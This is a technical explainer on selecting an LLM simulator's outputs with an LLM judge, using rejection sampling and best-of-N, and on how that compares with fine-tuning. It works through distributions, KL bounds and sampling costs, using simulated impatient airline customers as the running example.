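# Selecting model outputs with an LLM judge to match a target behaviour, and how this compares with fine-tuning

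## The generator, the judge and the target

A large language model writes by sampling, so running the same prompt twice usually gives two different texts. To select outputs with an LLM judge, a developer draws many samples from one model, has a second model score how well each fits a written description of the wanted output, and discards those that fit badly. Neither model changes. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the first model further on examples so that it produces the wanted kind of output directly.

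Fine-tuning and selection are both methods of controllable text generation. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, divide such methods into those that act during training and those that act at inference, when the finished model is in use. This makes fine-tuning a training method and selection an inference method.

### An impatient customer

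Suppose a developer has built an agent that books flights by chat and wants to know how it handles impatient customers. Hiring several hundred people to act impatient would be slow and expensive, so the developer has a language model play the customer. Simulated users like this are common in agent testing. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the benchmark τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each with a simulated customer. An agent passes a task only if the database ends in exactly the right state and the customer has received all the information the task requires.

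Impatience is worth testing separately because it changes where a conversation goes. *AgentWorld* (2026), a tool that gives simulated users personality scores, starts from the premise that the same request, such as a $50 transfer to a friend, exposes different failures with a patient person and an impatient one. *CRAB-Bench* (Wang, Sivaraman and Li, 2026) came close to the developer's problem by testing trip-booking agents on terse, neutral and impatient customers. When these more realistic customers replaced a generic simulated user, the success rates of four agents fell by between 19% and 57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.52 to 0.32. The way customers held back information lowered success the most, while impatience sometimes helped because customers' complaints alerted the agent to its errors.

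### From a description to a kept output

The procedure has four steps.

1. Write the target, the description that an output should match. It can be a persona, a goal or an outcome, and papers often call it the "control". Here it might read: "The customer wants a morning flight from Boston to Denver on Friday. The customer is impatient, writes short messages and objects to repeated questions."
2. Sample N candidates from the generator, the language model that plays the customer. In the plainest version the generator's own prompt contains the trip and leaves out the impatience.
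3. Pass each candidate to the judge, a language model that scores how well it matches the target.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score, or keep every candidate that passes.

An invented judge prompt for this target could be as short as this:

> You will see a description of a customer, the conversation so far, and one possible next message from the customer. Give a whole number from 0 to 10 for how well the message fits the description. 0 means that it contradicts the description and 10 means that it fits completely. Answer with the number only.

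Say the agent has just asked, for the second time, which day the customer wants to fly. The generator produces three replies and the judge scores them (the scores are invented too):

| Candidate | The customer's next message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Friday. I said that already. Can you just show me the flights?" | 9 |
| B | "Friday, please, and in the morning if you have anything. Thanks!" | 2 |
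| C | "I am extremely impatient and these repeated questions are unacceptable. I require a morning flight from Boston to Denver this Friday, one passenger, economy class." | 8 |

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar prompt to keep simulated shoppers on script. The judge is given a description of the shopper and the task, followed by one candidate reply, and returns a whole number from 0 to 10. The rubric gives full marks to replies whose order or personal details match the task, and marks down replies such as "I don't remember". If a developer wanted a forgetful customer, the same rubric would mark down the replies they wanted, so the wording of the judge prompt deserves as much care as the target.

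The judge can also read all the candidates in one prompt and name a winner. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) covers both methods and favours scoring each candidate alone, because early impressions can affect later judgments. A judge that only names a winner also gives no score to compare with a pass mark.

### A pass mark or the highest score

Rejection sampling means drawing candidates and keeping each one that passes a fixed test. With a pass mark of 7, the developer keeps A and C. Best-of-N means drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest judge score, which here is A. The difference is clearest when no candidate passes. If all three replies had been at least as sunny as B, rejection sampling would have kept none of them, and the developer would have had to draw again, perhaps many times. Best-of-3 would still have returned the least sunny reply.

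Papers use the names "rejection sampling" and "best-of-N" inconsistently. An appendix to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers use "rejection sampling" for best-of-N. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025), for example, has a section headed "Best-of-N Search (Rejection Sampling)". In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), rejection sampling also involves fine-tuning the model on the selected outputs, while best-of-N leaves the model unchanged. Statisticians use "rejection sampling" in an older, stricter sense. They accept each sample with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the distribution they want, relative to the one they are drawing from. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) applies this method to language models. A pass mark is the simplest case, where the acceptance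 probability is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

How well selection works depends largely on two rates. The match rate, *p*, is the share of the generator's outputs before selection that truly match the target. When the target is impatience and 4 in every 100 customers it simulates are impatient, *p* is 0.04. The false-positive rate is the share of non-matching candidates that the judge accepts. A cheerful message about an urgent trip that scores 8 for impatience is a false positive. Whether an output truly matches has to be determined by something other than the judge's own score, such as a careful human reading.

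### One message at a time, or the whole conversation

A candidate can be a single turn, as in the table, or a complete conversation. In turn-by-turn selection, the generator drafts N messages each time the customer is due to write, the judge picks one, the agent answers it, and the generator drafts the next N messages in reply. In whole-conversation selection, the developer runs N separate conversations with the agent to the end, and the judge then selects from the transcripts.

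Prabhakar and colleagues used both rejection sampling and best-of-n, in the strict sense of each term, in one project. They wanted training data in which the agent succeeded, so they applied rejection sampling to whole conversations. They ran each task up to three times and kept every distinct conversation that ended with the right database state and the right answers, using an automatic comparison against known answers instead of an LLM judge. Within the conversations, they used best-of-4 on the simulated customer's replies, because a simulated customer can drift from its instructions over a long exchange.

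Prabhakar and colleagues then tried the best-of-4 customers on the retail part of τ-bench. The variance of GPT-4o's success rate over five trials fell from 11.1 to 2.6, and its average success rate rose from 62.8% to 67.0%. They count both changes as improvements, but the higher average is not clearly one, because only the customer changed and the agent stayed the same. Some of the rise may come from removing failures that were the customer's fault, and some from customers who are easier to serve, since the judge rewarded those who gave correct details.

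Developers can also apply turn-by-turn selection to the agent. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model guides the agent's own run this way. Even the failed runs improved, with more ending in a wrong answer that the agent had worked through and tested, and fewer stalling because of a bad habit.

For some targets, such as a customer who gives up before paying, the judge needs the whole transcript. The transcript also includes the agent's messages, so the agent's behaviour can bias the selection. If the developer keeps the conversations in which the customer lost patience, the collection will overrepresent those in which the agent gave the customer good reason to, and the agent will look worse than it is.

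### Prompting and conditioned fine-tuning

The obvious first approach is prompting, which means putting the target in the generator's own instructions. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and Tel Aviv University that compares selection with its alternatives, does this with a short template. The template instructs the model to act as a realistic user, stay in character and keep its replies natural and concise, followed by the target. Prompting and selection combine easily. Prabhakar's project gave its shoppers instructions and then applied best-of-4 selection.

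Conditioned fine-tuning takes more work. The developer collects real conversations, adds a description to each of the target behaviour it shows, and trains the generator to write the user's messages from that description. Afterwards the developer can supply a description as a prompt. Usually a model writes these descriptions after reading the finished conversations, so a label such as "easily frustrated" may reflect how the agent in the original conversation treated the customer. A generator trained on such labels can produce angry messages even when a new agent makes no mistakes. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, the distortion that arises when a model is conditioned on a label derived from how the whole conversation turned out.

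### Fitting the persona and resembling a person

Candidate C deserved its score of 8 under the judge's instructions, because it is impatient and objects to the repeated question. But hardly anyone who is losing patience says so and then lists the passenger count and cabin class. C has good adherence (how well an output matches the target) but poor fidelity (how closely outputs resemble real examples in everything the target does not specify).

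Liang and colleagues make a related distinction between meeting the control condition and keeping the text fluent, helpful and diverse. Polished prose is the wrong standard for a simulated customer. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that a third of real users' messages to chatbots only repeated what the user had already said.

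High adherence to a persona can be a warning sign that a simulator is unrealistic. Tennenholtz and colleagues had a judge rate how well real and simulated users matched persona descriptions drawn from real people's conversations. The real people scored 0.89 against their own descriptions, while prompted simulators scored 0.96. The simulators also took more turns, averaging 7.85 compared with 4.31 for the real people.

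In tests by Gul and colleagues, a prompted GPT-5.6-Sol conveyed 79.7% of what its task required, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed as natural, even though only one of three detectors had to rate a conversation more likely real than not. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on real chats, passed 50.2% of the time but conveyed only 64.2% of what its task required. Gul and colleagues argue that each conversation has to pass both tests, since a simulator could do well on both averages even if every conversation failed one of the tests. Under their joint standard, which also checks for basic errors and a proper ending, 13.0% of UserLM-8B's conversations were usable, compared with 6.7% of GPT-5.6-Sol's and 80.2% of real conversations.

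Customer service shows the same shortfall. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 LLM simulators on τ-bench and finds that the simulators are an "easy mode" that inflates the agents' success. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) uses that paper's index of human likeness and reports scores of 90.7 for real airline customers, 67.5 for the benchmark's default simulated customer and 60.2 for a simulated customer with a fixed "Emotional" behaviour program. The last score does not necessarily show a worse simulation, because an emotional customer ought to differ from the average one. The fair comparison for an impatient simulated customer is with impatient people, who are harder to find in the logs.

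The best evidence that simulated users don't have to be low-fidelity comes from programming. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators looked at pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and picked the one they thought was real. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show that they could tell the difference. Trained detectors may be better at telling them apart.

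Fidelity needs its own test, preferably one that compares the outputs with real conversations, because adding "and sounds like a real person" to the judge prompt may not be enough. When Gul and colleagues trained a simulator with an LLM judge's rating of naturalness in the reward, 14.0% or 24.5% of its conversations passed as natural, depending on how they framed the judge's task. With no naturalness reward, 42.0% passed. Selection may not go as badly wrong, because picking the best of a few samples exploits a judge's weak spots less than training does.

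### Why developers choose selection

Selection's advantages are mostly practical. It doesn't need access to the generator's weights, so it works on commercial models available only through an API. The developer can also change the target at any time. To switch from impatient customers to forgetful ones, the developer rewrites the judge prompt and can rescore old transcripts with the same agent before generating new ones.

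Selection also leaves the generator unchanged, so if it already writes like a real customer, there is no retraining to spoil that. But selection can only choose among messages the generator produces, so it cannot supply a kind of customer that the generator never plays. The simulators in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. A generator like that will seldom write an angry message to an airline, and the developer may have to sample many candidates to find one. For the personas that Tennenholtz and colleagues tried, even 512 conversations per target were too few.

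## What distribution the selected outputs follow

A generator gives every possible message some probability of appearing, and simple algebra shows how selection changes those probabilities. This matters to a developer who tests an agent on 500 simulated impatient customers, because each customer has to be convincing and the group has to contain the right mixture of types.

### Keeping every match

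Assume for now that the judge is exact: it accepts every matching candidate and nothing else. Write G(y) for the generator's chance of producing the output y. The developer draws until a candidate passes. A given matching output y can arrive on the first draw, with probability G(y). It can arrive on the second, with probability (1 − p) × G(y), because the first draw has to fail. It can arrive on the third with probability (1 − p)² × G(y), and so on. These terms add up to

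> G(y) / p

for every matching output, and to zero for the rest. This is the generator's own distribution conditioned on the target. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the same result for any score threshold. Each matching output becomes 1/p times as probable as before, so the ratios between matching outputs stay the same. For Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, keeping those ratios is what separates proper conditioning from other ways of making a model comply. Drawing a fixed batch and keeping everything that passes works equally well.

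Suppose the target behaviour is a customer asking for a manager, which happens in 2% of the generator's messages. The customer asks politely in 1.2% of all messages, curtly in 0.6% and in capital letters in 0.2%. After selection by an exact judge, these shares become 60%, 30% and 10%. Selection can still shift other features, such as length. If the generator's manager-seeking customers write shorter messages than the others, the selected messages will correctly be shorter on average than the generator's full output.

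Exact selection preserves the generator's proportions among matching outputs, which may differ from those among real people. Tennenholtz and colleagues define the goal of controllable simulation as sampling from the true conditional distribution of real users' behaviour. Exact selection achieves this only if the generator's matching outputs already have the right proportions. If most real customers who ask for a manager are curt, but 60% of the generator's are polite, a perfect judge will still select 60% polite ones. Even a large error in how often the generator produces customers who ask for a manager doesn't change these proportions, because *p* cancels out. It only affects how much the developer pays to generate enough matching outputs.

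Real judges make mistakes, but the same algebra applies. If the judge accepts output y with probability a(y), the kept outputs follow a distribution proportional to G(y) × a(y). A judge that misses half of the matches at random, and accepts nothing else, therefore leaves the mixture unchanged, and the developer only has to draw more outputs. The mixture changes when the judge misses some kinds of match more often than others. Suppose it accepts 90% of the polite and curt requests but only 30% of those in capitals, perhaps because it misclassifies them as spam. The share in capitals then falls from 10% to 3.6%. The formula also covers non-matching outputs that the judge sometimes accepts.

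A developer can also deliberately make the chance of acceptance rise with the score. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes among its targets a "tilted" distribution, which multiplies each output's probability under the model by the exponential of its score. With scores from 0 to 10, accepting a candidate of score s with probability e^((s − 10)/β) produces a distribution of this kind. At β = 2, a candidate scoring 10 always passes, one scoring 9 passes 61% of the time and one scoring 8 passes 37% of the time. A smaller β lowers the pass rate for every score below 10.

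### Forcing each token to comply

Exact conditioning can waste a lot of computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked for test files for the SQLite database, only 2 of 500 samples obeyed the required grammar. Constrained decoding avoids this waste by blocking every token (a word or piece of a word) that would make the text invalid. The model then picks among the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. Every finished output obeys the grammar, but the outputs follow a different distribution from the one exact conditioning would give.

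Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example in which a model writes strings of five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The rule allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1. These 17 strings are equally likely under the model, so rejection sampling returns each with probability 1/17. Constrained decoding allows either digit at the first step, so it picks 0 half the time. Only zeros can follow that 0, so it returns 00000 with probability 1/2.

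The blocking step ignores what happens later. A string that starts with 1 is certain to be valid, while one that starts with 0 has a 1 in 16 chance. The correct rule for each step is

> chance of a token, given the target ∝ its chance under the generator × the chance that the rest will comply

where ∝ means "proportional to". Here it gives 1/2 × 1/16 for a 0 and 1/2 × 1 for a 1, which is a ratio of 1 to 16, as it should be. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that blocking alone is exact only when the second factor is the same for every allowed token.

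A model can obey a constraint at every step and still fail to produce a sensible, finished output. Lipkin and colleagues describe a model that is writing about a fixed-rate mortgage but may not use words longer than five letters. It can write "mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no sensible way to continue. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) add in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that a constrained model can keep opening brackets and never finish.

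Nie and colleagues measured the distortion with Qwen3-8B, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 for small JSON formats (a standard way to write structured data) with 3 to 24 valid strings, and 0.996 for nested brackets. Drawing more samples does not reduce the distortion, because they all come from the wrong distribution, but estimating the missing factor does. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to predict this factor from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. This cut the divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its value with blocking alone, and took at most 1.25 times as long to run.

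A developer using an LLM judge will rarely block tokens, because a grammar can't describe a behaviour like a customer's impatience. But the same factor is missing when the judge selects a conversation's messages one at a time.

### Taking the highest score

Best-of-N always returns something, and this alone separates it from conditioning. Suppose that the judge is exact but gives only a pass or a fail, and that the developer picks at random among the candidates that pass. The chance that all N candidates fail is (1 − p)^N, so best-of-N returns a match with probability

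> 1 − (1 − p)^N

and a non-match otherwise. When it does return a match, that match is a fair draw from the conditional distribution. At *p* = 0.02 and N = 16 the formula gives 28%, so 72% of the "selected" customers never ask for a manager. As N grows the failures die out, and best-of-N with a pass/fail judge does approach exact conditioning.

With a graded judge it approaches something else. Beirami and colleagues give the distribution exactly. Let F(y) be the chance that a fresh candidate scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability

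> F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The first term is the probability that none of the N candidates scores higher than y, and subtracting the second removes the cases in which they all score lower than y. The same formula works for a group of outputs that share a score.

Suppose the judge gives 10 to requests for a manager written in capitals, 9 to curt ones, 8 to polite ones and 0 to everything else. All three kinds of request match the target, and their scores differ only because the judge scores more striking requests higher.

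| Method | No request | Polite | Curt | In capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, no selection | 98% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Exact rejection sampling | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Best-of-16 | 72.4% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 27.4% | 32.4% | 28.2% | 12.0% |
| Best-of-512 | under 0.01% | 1.6% | 34.2% | 64.1% |

No value of N reproduces the second row. At N = 16, most of the outputs miss the target. By N = 512, nearly all of them match, but customers who write in capitals have grown from a tenth of the matches to almost two-thirds, and the polite majority has almost disappeared. Raising N further leaves only the customers who write in capitals. On a whole-number scale with random tie-breaking, the selected outputs approach the generator's distribution conditioned on getting the top mark, which is a narrower target than the developer specified. If the judge gives its top marks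 to caricatures, a large N will select caricatures.

### How far selection moves the generator

The usual measure of how far selection moves the distribution of outputs from the generator's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over outputs drawn from the selected distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means that selection left the distribution unchanged.

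Exact rejection sampling makes every kept output 1/*p* times as probable as before, so the divergence from the original distribution is log(1/*p*), which is 3.91 nats at *p* = 0.02. No method that returns only matching outputs can have a smaller divergence.

For best-of-N, many papers have used the formula

> log N − (N − 1)/N

as if it were the exact value. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. It gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 5.24 at N = 512. To see where it comes from, replace each candidate's score by its rank, as a number v between 0 and 1 that is uniformly distributed for an unselected candidate. The highest of N such numbers has density N × v^(N − 1), and the divergence of that density from the uniform one is exactly the formula. Real outputs come in lumps, since a single message can occupy a whole stretch of ranks, and lumping can only lower the divergence.

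The proof assumes N independent draws, a finite number of possible outputs, and no two outputs with the same score. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 often produces ties, which violate the last assumption. Breaking ties at random preserves the bound, because it is equivalent to adding a tiny random amount to each score.

The bound is less accurate when the generator often repeats the same outputs. If no single output has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. Whole conversations vary so much that δ is tiny and the bound is nearly exact, provided the judge rarely gives ties. Short answers repeat more often, and Beirami and colleagues found the bound clearly too high at N of about 20 when Gemma 2 9B answered "What is the capital of France?" Ties also make the bound too high. In the manager example, the true divergence of best-of-16 is only 0.51 nats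 because 98% of the messages share a score of 0.

Best-of-512 in that example has a divergence of 5.09 nats, which is 1.18 more than exact rejection requires. Almost all of its outputs match, so the extra divergence comes from favouring the matching customers that the judge finds most striking.

The choice between best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, and drawing outputs until one meets a score threshold depends on the purpose. Beirami and colleagues compare the two by how often a selected output outscores an unselected one for a given divergence from the model's original distribution. Best-of-N does better on this measure, and in their examples it comes close to the best that any method could do. The measure suits a developer who wants a good answer to a maths question, where a higher score is better. A developer who wants a representative set of customers asking for a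 manager should prefer a threshold, because they don't need the highest-scoring example.

### The best turn and the whole conversation

The algebra so far is the same whether a candidate is a message or a complete conversation. The distinction matters when the target describes the whole conversation but the judge picks one message at a time.

In this example, the target is a customer who gives up before paying. The customer writes an opening message, the agent replies, and the customer writes a second message that either continues the conversation or gives up. The generator writes a polite opening 80% of the time and a curt one 20% of the time. After either kind of opening, the agent needlessly repeats a question 20% of the time. All numbers in this example are invented.

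| Opening | Agent's reply | Share of all conversations | Chance that the customer gives up | Share of the conversations that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Helpful | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Polite | Repeats a question | 16% | 25% | 66.7% |
| Curt | Helpful | 16% | 5% | 13.3% |
| Curt | Repeats a question | 4% | 30% | 20% |

Overall, 6% of the conversations match the target behaviour. A judge that makes no errors and reads each conversation to the end keeps exactly those, and in two-thirds of them the customer opened politely.

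If the judge chooses the opening message on its own and is asked which candidate best fits a customer who will give up, it will presumably pick a curt one whenever there is one. With enough candidates, every customer opens curtly, when only a third should. A lenient judge that passes any opening compatible with giving up leaves the curt share too low, at 20%. Constrained decoding makes the same error with tokens instead of messages.

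To choose correctly, the judge needs to know the chance that the rest of the conversation will match. That chance is 5% after a polite opening (0.2 × 25%) and 10% after a curt one (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). The judge should therefore accept every curt opening and half of the polite ones, which gives 20 curt openings for every 40 polite ones, making one-third of the accepted openings curt. Best-of-N would give the wrong proportion even if the judge knew both chances, because it would always choose a curt opening over a polite one.

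The developer has to estimate these chances, for example by running the conversation forward several times from each candidate message and counting the matches, which multiplies the work. The estimates also become outdated when the agent changes. If the developer repairs the agent so that it never repeats a question, a polite opening never leads to giving up, and the correct share of curt openings rises to 100%. Tennenholtz and colleagues work through a similar case with two kinds of request, A and B, that users make equally often. Among successful conversations, A accounts for two-thirds with an accommodating agent and five-sixths with a strict one, even though the users are the same.

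Selecting whole conversations also changes the distribution of the agent's replies. Tennenholtz and colleagues write the probability of a simulated conversation as a product of the probabilities of the user's turns and the agent's turns. Selection changes both, so keeping only conversations in which the customer gives up makes the agent look worse than it is. In the table, the agent repeats a question in 87% of the matching conversations, against 20% of all conversations.

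Selecting only the customer's messages doesn't change how the agent replies, but the target may then be unreachable. Even with the correct mixture of openings, 53% of conversations (two-thirds open politely, and 80% of those get a helpful reply) reach a point where the customer has no reason to leave and the generator never writes a message giving up. The judge then has no suitable message to select, much like the dead end at "mortg". So for an outcome such as giving up, selecting the customer's messages alone cannot reproduce the conditional distribution over whole conversations. A trait fixed beforehand, such as a short temper, is easier to match in this respect. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that, given the conversation so far, such a trait carries no further information about the agent's next reply, so conditioning on it doesn't change how the agent replies.

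Repeated selection also allows more drift from the model's original distribution. Beirami and colleagues prove that when best-of-N picks a text block by block, the bound on the divergence is the single-choice bound times the expected number of blocks. For a customer who writes five messages, best-of-16 at every turn could move the distribution by up to 9.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for one choice among 16 whole conversations. Some of that drift is useful if the judge is selecting for the right target numbers, because choosing among 16 options at each of five turns can produce combinations of messages that 16 whole conversations would almost never contain.

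### What the generator never writes

Every formula above multiplies or rearranges the generator's own probabilities, so selection cannot produce an output that has probability zero under the generator.

A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, although common sampling settings discard the least likely tokens and make some texts impossible. In practice, the limit on selection depends on how unlikely the wanted outputs are under the generator. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a coverage coefficient, which is how many times more probable an output is under the wanted distribution than under the generator, averaged over outputs drawn from the wanted distribution. For exact conditioning the coefficient is 1/*p*, or 50 at *p* = 0.02, and it grows without limit as the target gets rarer. Huang and colleagues also prove that,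 in the worst case, the shortfall in quality grows with the square root of this coefficient for any method that samples from the generator and scores with an imperfect judge, whatever selection rule it uses.

When the generator produces the target behaviour but misses some forms of it, the problem is harder to notice than when it never produces the behaviour at all. Suppose the target is a customer asking for a manager, and the generator writes plenty of polite requests but no angry ones. The match rate looks good and every selected message fits the target, but the agent never encounters an angry customer. Only a comparison with real conversations would reveal the gap. More samples or a better judge would not, because each message the judge sees is fine.

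The developer's remaining option is to change the generator, most simply by asking for anger in its prompt. This can produce the missing messages and usually raises *p* as well. Selection then conditions the prompted generator's distribution instead of the original one, so the selected messages reflect whatever mixture of angry customers the prompt produces.

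## How many samples it takes and what they cost

Prompting for the missing behaviour also makes selection cheaper, because the developer has to draw fewer candidates when the match rate is higher. If a prompt raises the match rate *p* from 0.02 to 0.2, the average number of candidates per match falls from 50 to 5.

To see why, write E for the average number of draws up to and including the first match. The developer always makes one draw. With probability 1 − *p* it fails and they are back where they started, so E = 1 + (1 − *p*) × E, which gives

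> E = 1/p

An average makes a poor budget, though. At *p* = 0.02, a batch of 50 candidates contains no match 36% of the time. For a chance c of at least one match, the developer needs

> n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

draws, rounded up. At *p* = 0.02 that is 149 draws for a 95% chance and 228 for 99%. For a rare target and 95% confidence, the formula is close to 3/*p*. It also works in reverse: if a pilot run of 149 conversations contains no match, the developer can be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.02.

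The number of draws needed is proportionally more predictable for a large collection than for a single match. Collecting 500 impatient customers at *p* = 0.02 takes 25,000 draws on average, and roughly 7% more draws give a 95% chance of reaching 500. If the developer wants one customer for each of 500 different personas, however, each persona needs its own search. At 149 draws per persona, the total is 74,500 draws, and about 25 personas will still have no match.

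These figures assume a judge that recognises every match. If it recognises only 80% of them, the average number of draws per kept match rises from 50 to 62.5. The number of draws also depends on how far selection has to move the generator's output distribution. Lipkin and colleagues point out that the expected number grows exponentially with the KL divergence, which measures this shift, so each extra nat multiplies it by about 2.7.

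### Longer conversations

Suppose all five of a customer's messages must sound impatient, and each generated message does so with probability 0.3, regardless of what came before. A whole conversation then matches with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.00243. Selecting among whole conversations takes an average of about 412 conversations, or 2,058 customer messages, to find one match. Selecting turn by turn means redrawing each message until it fits, which takes an average of about 3.3 draws per message, or 17 in total.

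The judge can also read each conversation as it unfolds, and the developer can abandon the conversation at the first message that doesn't fit the target behaviour. This gives the same distribution as judging finished conversations, because it discards only conversations that would have failed anyway.

| Customer messages in the conversation | Drawn, judging whole conversations | Drawn, abandoning at the first misfit | Drawn, selecting turn by turn |
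|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 111 | 51 | 10 |
| 5 | 2,058 | 586 | 17 |
| 10 | 1.7 million | 242,000 | 33 |

The independence assumption may overstate how many samples whole-conversation selection needs, because a customer who starts out impatient will probably stay that way. If the first message fits with probability 0.3, and each later one fits with probability 0.8 when all the earlier ones have, then 12% of conversations match and the developer needs about 8 conversations instead of 412. The developer needs a pilot run to find out which case is closer to the truth.

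In the original example, turn-by-turn selection needs fewer samples without losing accuracy, because every fitting message is equally likely to lead to a fitting conversation. When some fitting messages are more likely to do so than others, as with the polite and curt openings in the previous section, turn-by-turn selection returns the wrong mixture.

It can also make the target stricter than the developer intended. A real impatient customer might write three ordinary messages and one sharp one, but a judge that picks the most impatient message at every turn will produce a customer who is impatient in every message.

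### A full account of the cost

The number of customer messages is only part of the bill. Suppose the developer uses best-of-16 on conversations with five customer messages and five agent replies. A customer message averages 30 tokens and an agent reply 120. The instructions take 300 tokens for the generator, 1,000 for the agent and 200 for the judge, which scores each candidate separately and answers with a number. Every call rereads the conversation so far. With these invented figures, the account looks like this:

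| | Whole conversations: calls | Whole conversations: tokens | Turn by turn: calls | Turn by turn: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 80 | 50,400 | 80 | 50,400 |
| Agent | 80 | 116,000 | 5 | 7,250 |
| Judge | 16 | 15,200 | 80 | 42,500 |
| Total | 176 | 181,600 | 165 | 100,150 |

Both methods use nearly the same number of calls, but whole-conversation selection processes 81% more tokens because the agent takes part in all 16 conversations. If the agent searches for flights, each conversation also adds tool calls and needs its own copy of the booking database.

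Token counts depend on how much text the server can reuse. The 16 candidates for one turn share a prompt, so a server can process it once. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) estimates costs by counting a prompt once and adding up the output of 16 completions. In the example, reusing prompts cuts the generator's tokens in turn-by-turn selection from 50,400 to 5,400. When the candidates are whole conversations, they share much less text because they diverge after the opening message.

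The size of each model matters too. For a standard model that uses all its parameters on every token, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates computation as

> 2 × parameters × tokens

and *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) adds up the generator's and the verifier's computation on the same basis, including how often the verifier runs. If the judge has ten times as many parameters as the generator and the agent, its tokens cost ten times as much. It then accounts for 48% of the computation in whole-conversation selection and 88% in turn-by-turn selection, and turn-by-turn selection becomes the more expensive of the two by about half. This comparison leaves out any savings from reusing prompts.

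A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring uses even more compute, and asking it for several judgments per candidate multiplies that amount. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) used competition maths problems to compare such judges with lighter models that output a score directly. At practical compute budgets, the lighter models performed better because they left nearly all the compute for generating candidates. The judges that wrote out their reasoning did better only at large budgets, where extra candidates had stopped helping much.

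A scorer can be far smaller than an LLM. *HSRM* (2026) describes one that reads the generator's stored internal states instead of processing the text again. It has about 3,500 times fewer parameters than a 7-billion-parameter verifier and needs roughly 100,000 times less computation per candidate. It matched that verifier on school maths problems with the larger generators. But it needs access to those internal states, which commercial APIs usually don't provide, and the developer can't switch it to a new target by rewriting a prompt.

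Published call counts often leave out some of the model calls required. Tennenholtz and colleagues list 56.8 "model calls" for selecting among 16 whole conversations, and 1,817.6 for 512. Both figures equal the number of conversations times 3.55, the average number of user turns from the simulator they sampled, so they appear to count only the simulator's messages. Adding an agent reply for each user turn and one judgment for each conversation would raise 56.8 to about 130. Their counts for turn-by-turn selection come to about nine calls for each candidate drawn per turn. Those conversations may have been longer, or the counts may include the judge's calls, so the two sets of counts may not be comparable.

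Estimates of computation can also be too low. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* uses two verifiers that share most of their layers. Its estimate counts the shared layers once, which gives a total of 8 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, but the implementation it tested ran the verifiers separately.

### Parallel sampling

A developer can run whole conversations in parallel because they don't depend on one another. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that best-of-N takes hardly any longer as N grows, provided there is enough hardware. In their tests, one H100 GPU could hold 120 responses at a time, so generating 480 took four GPUs. One GPU would have taken four times as long.

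Generating responses in a batch takes the same computation as generating them one at a time, but it uses the hardware better, because a GPU working on only a few responses leaves some of its capacity idle. Memory limits the batch size. The model stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished response, so fewer long conversations fit on a GPU than short ones.

The turns within a conversation still have to happen in order. If a customer message takes 1 second, an agent reply takes 3 and a judgment takes 2, five turns followed by one judgment take 22 seconds, however many conversations run in parallel. Turn-by-turn selection takes 30 seconds, because the judge has to run after every reply instead of once at the end.

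Parallel sampling can even increase the total computation, since the developer chooses the size of the batch before seeing any results. With these timings and *p* = 0.02, finding one match looks like this:

| Approach | Average conversations run | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time until a match | 50 | 18 minutes |
| Batches of 50 until a match | 79 | 35 seconds |
| 149 at once | 149, with a 5% chance of no match | 22 seconds |

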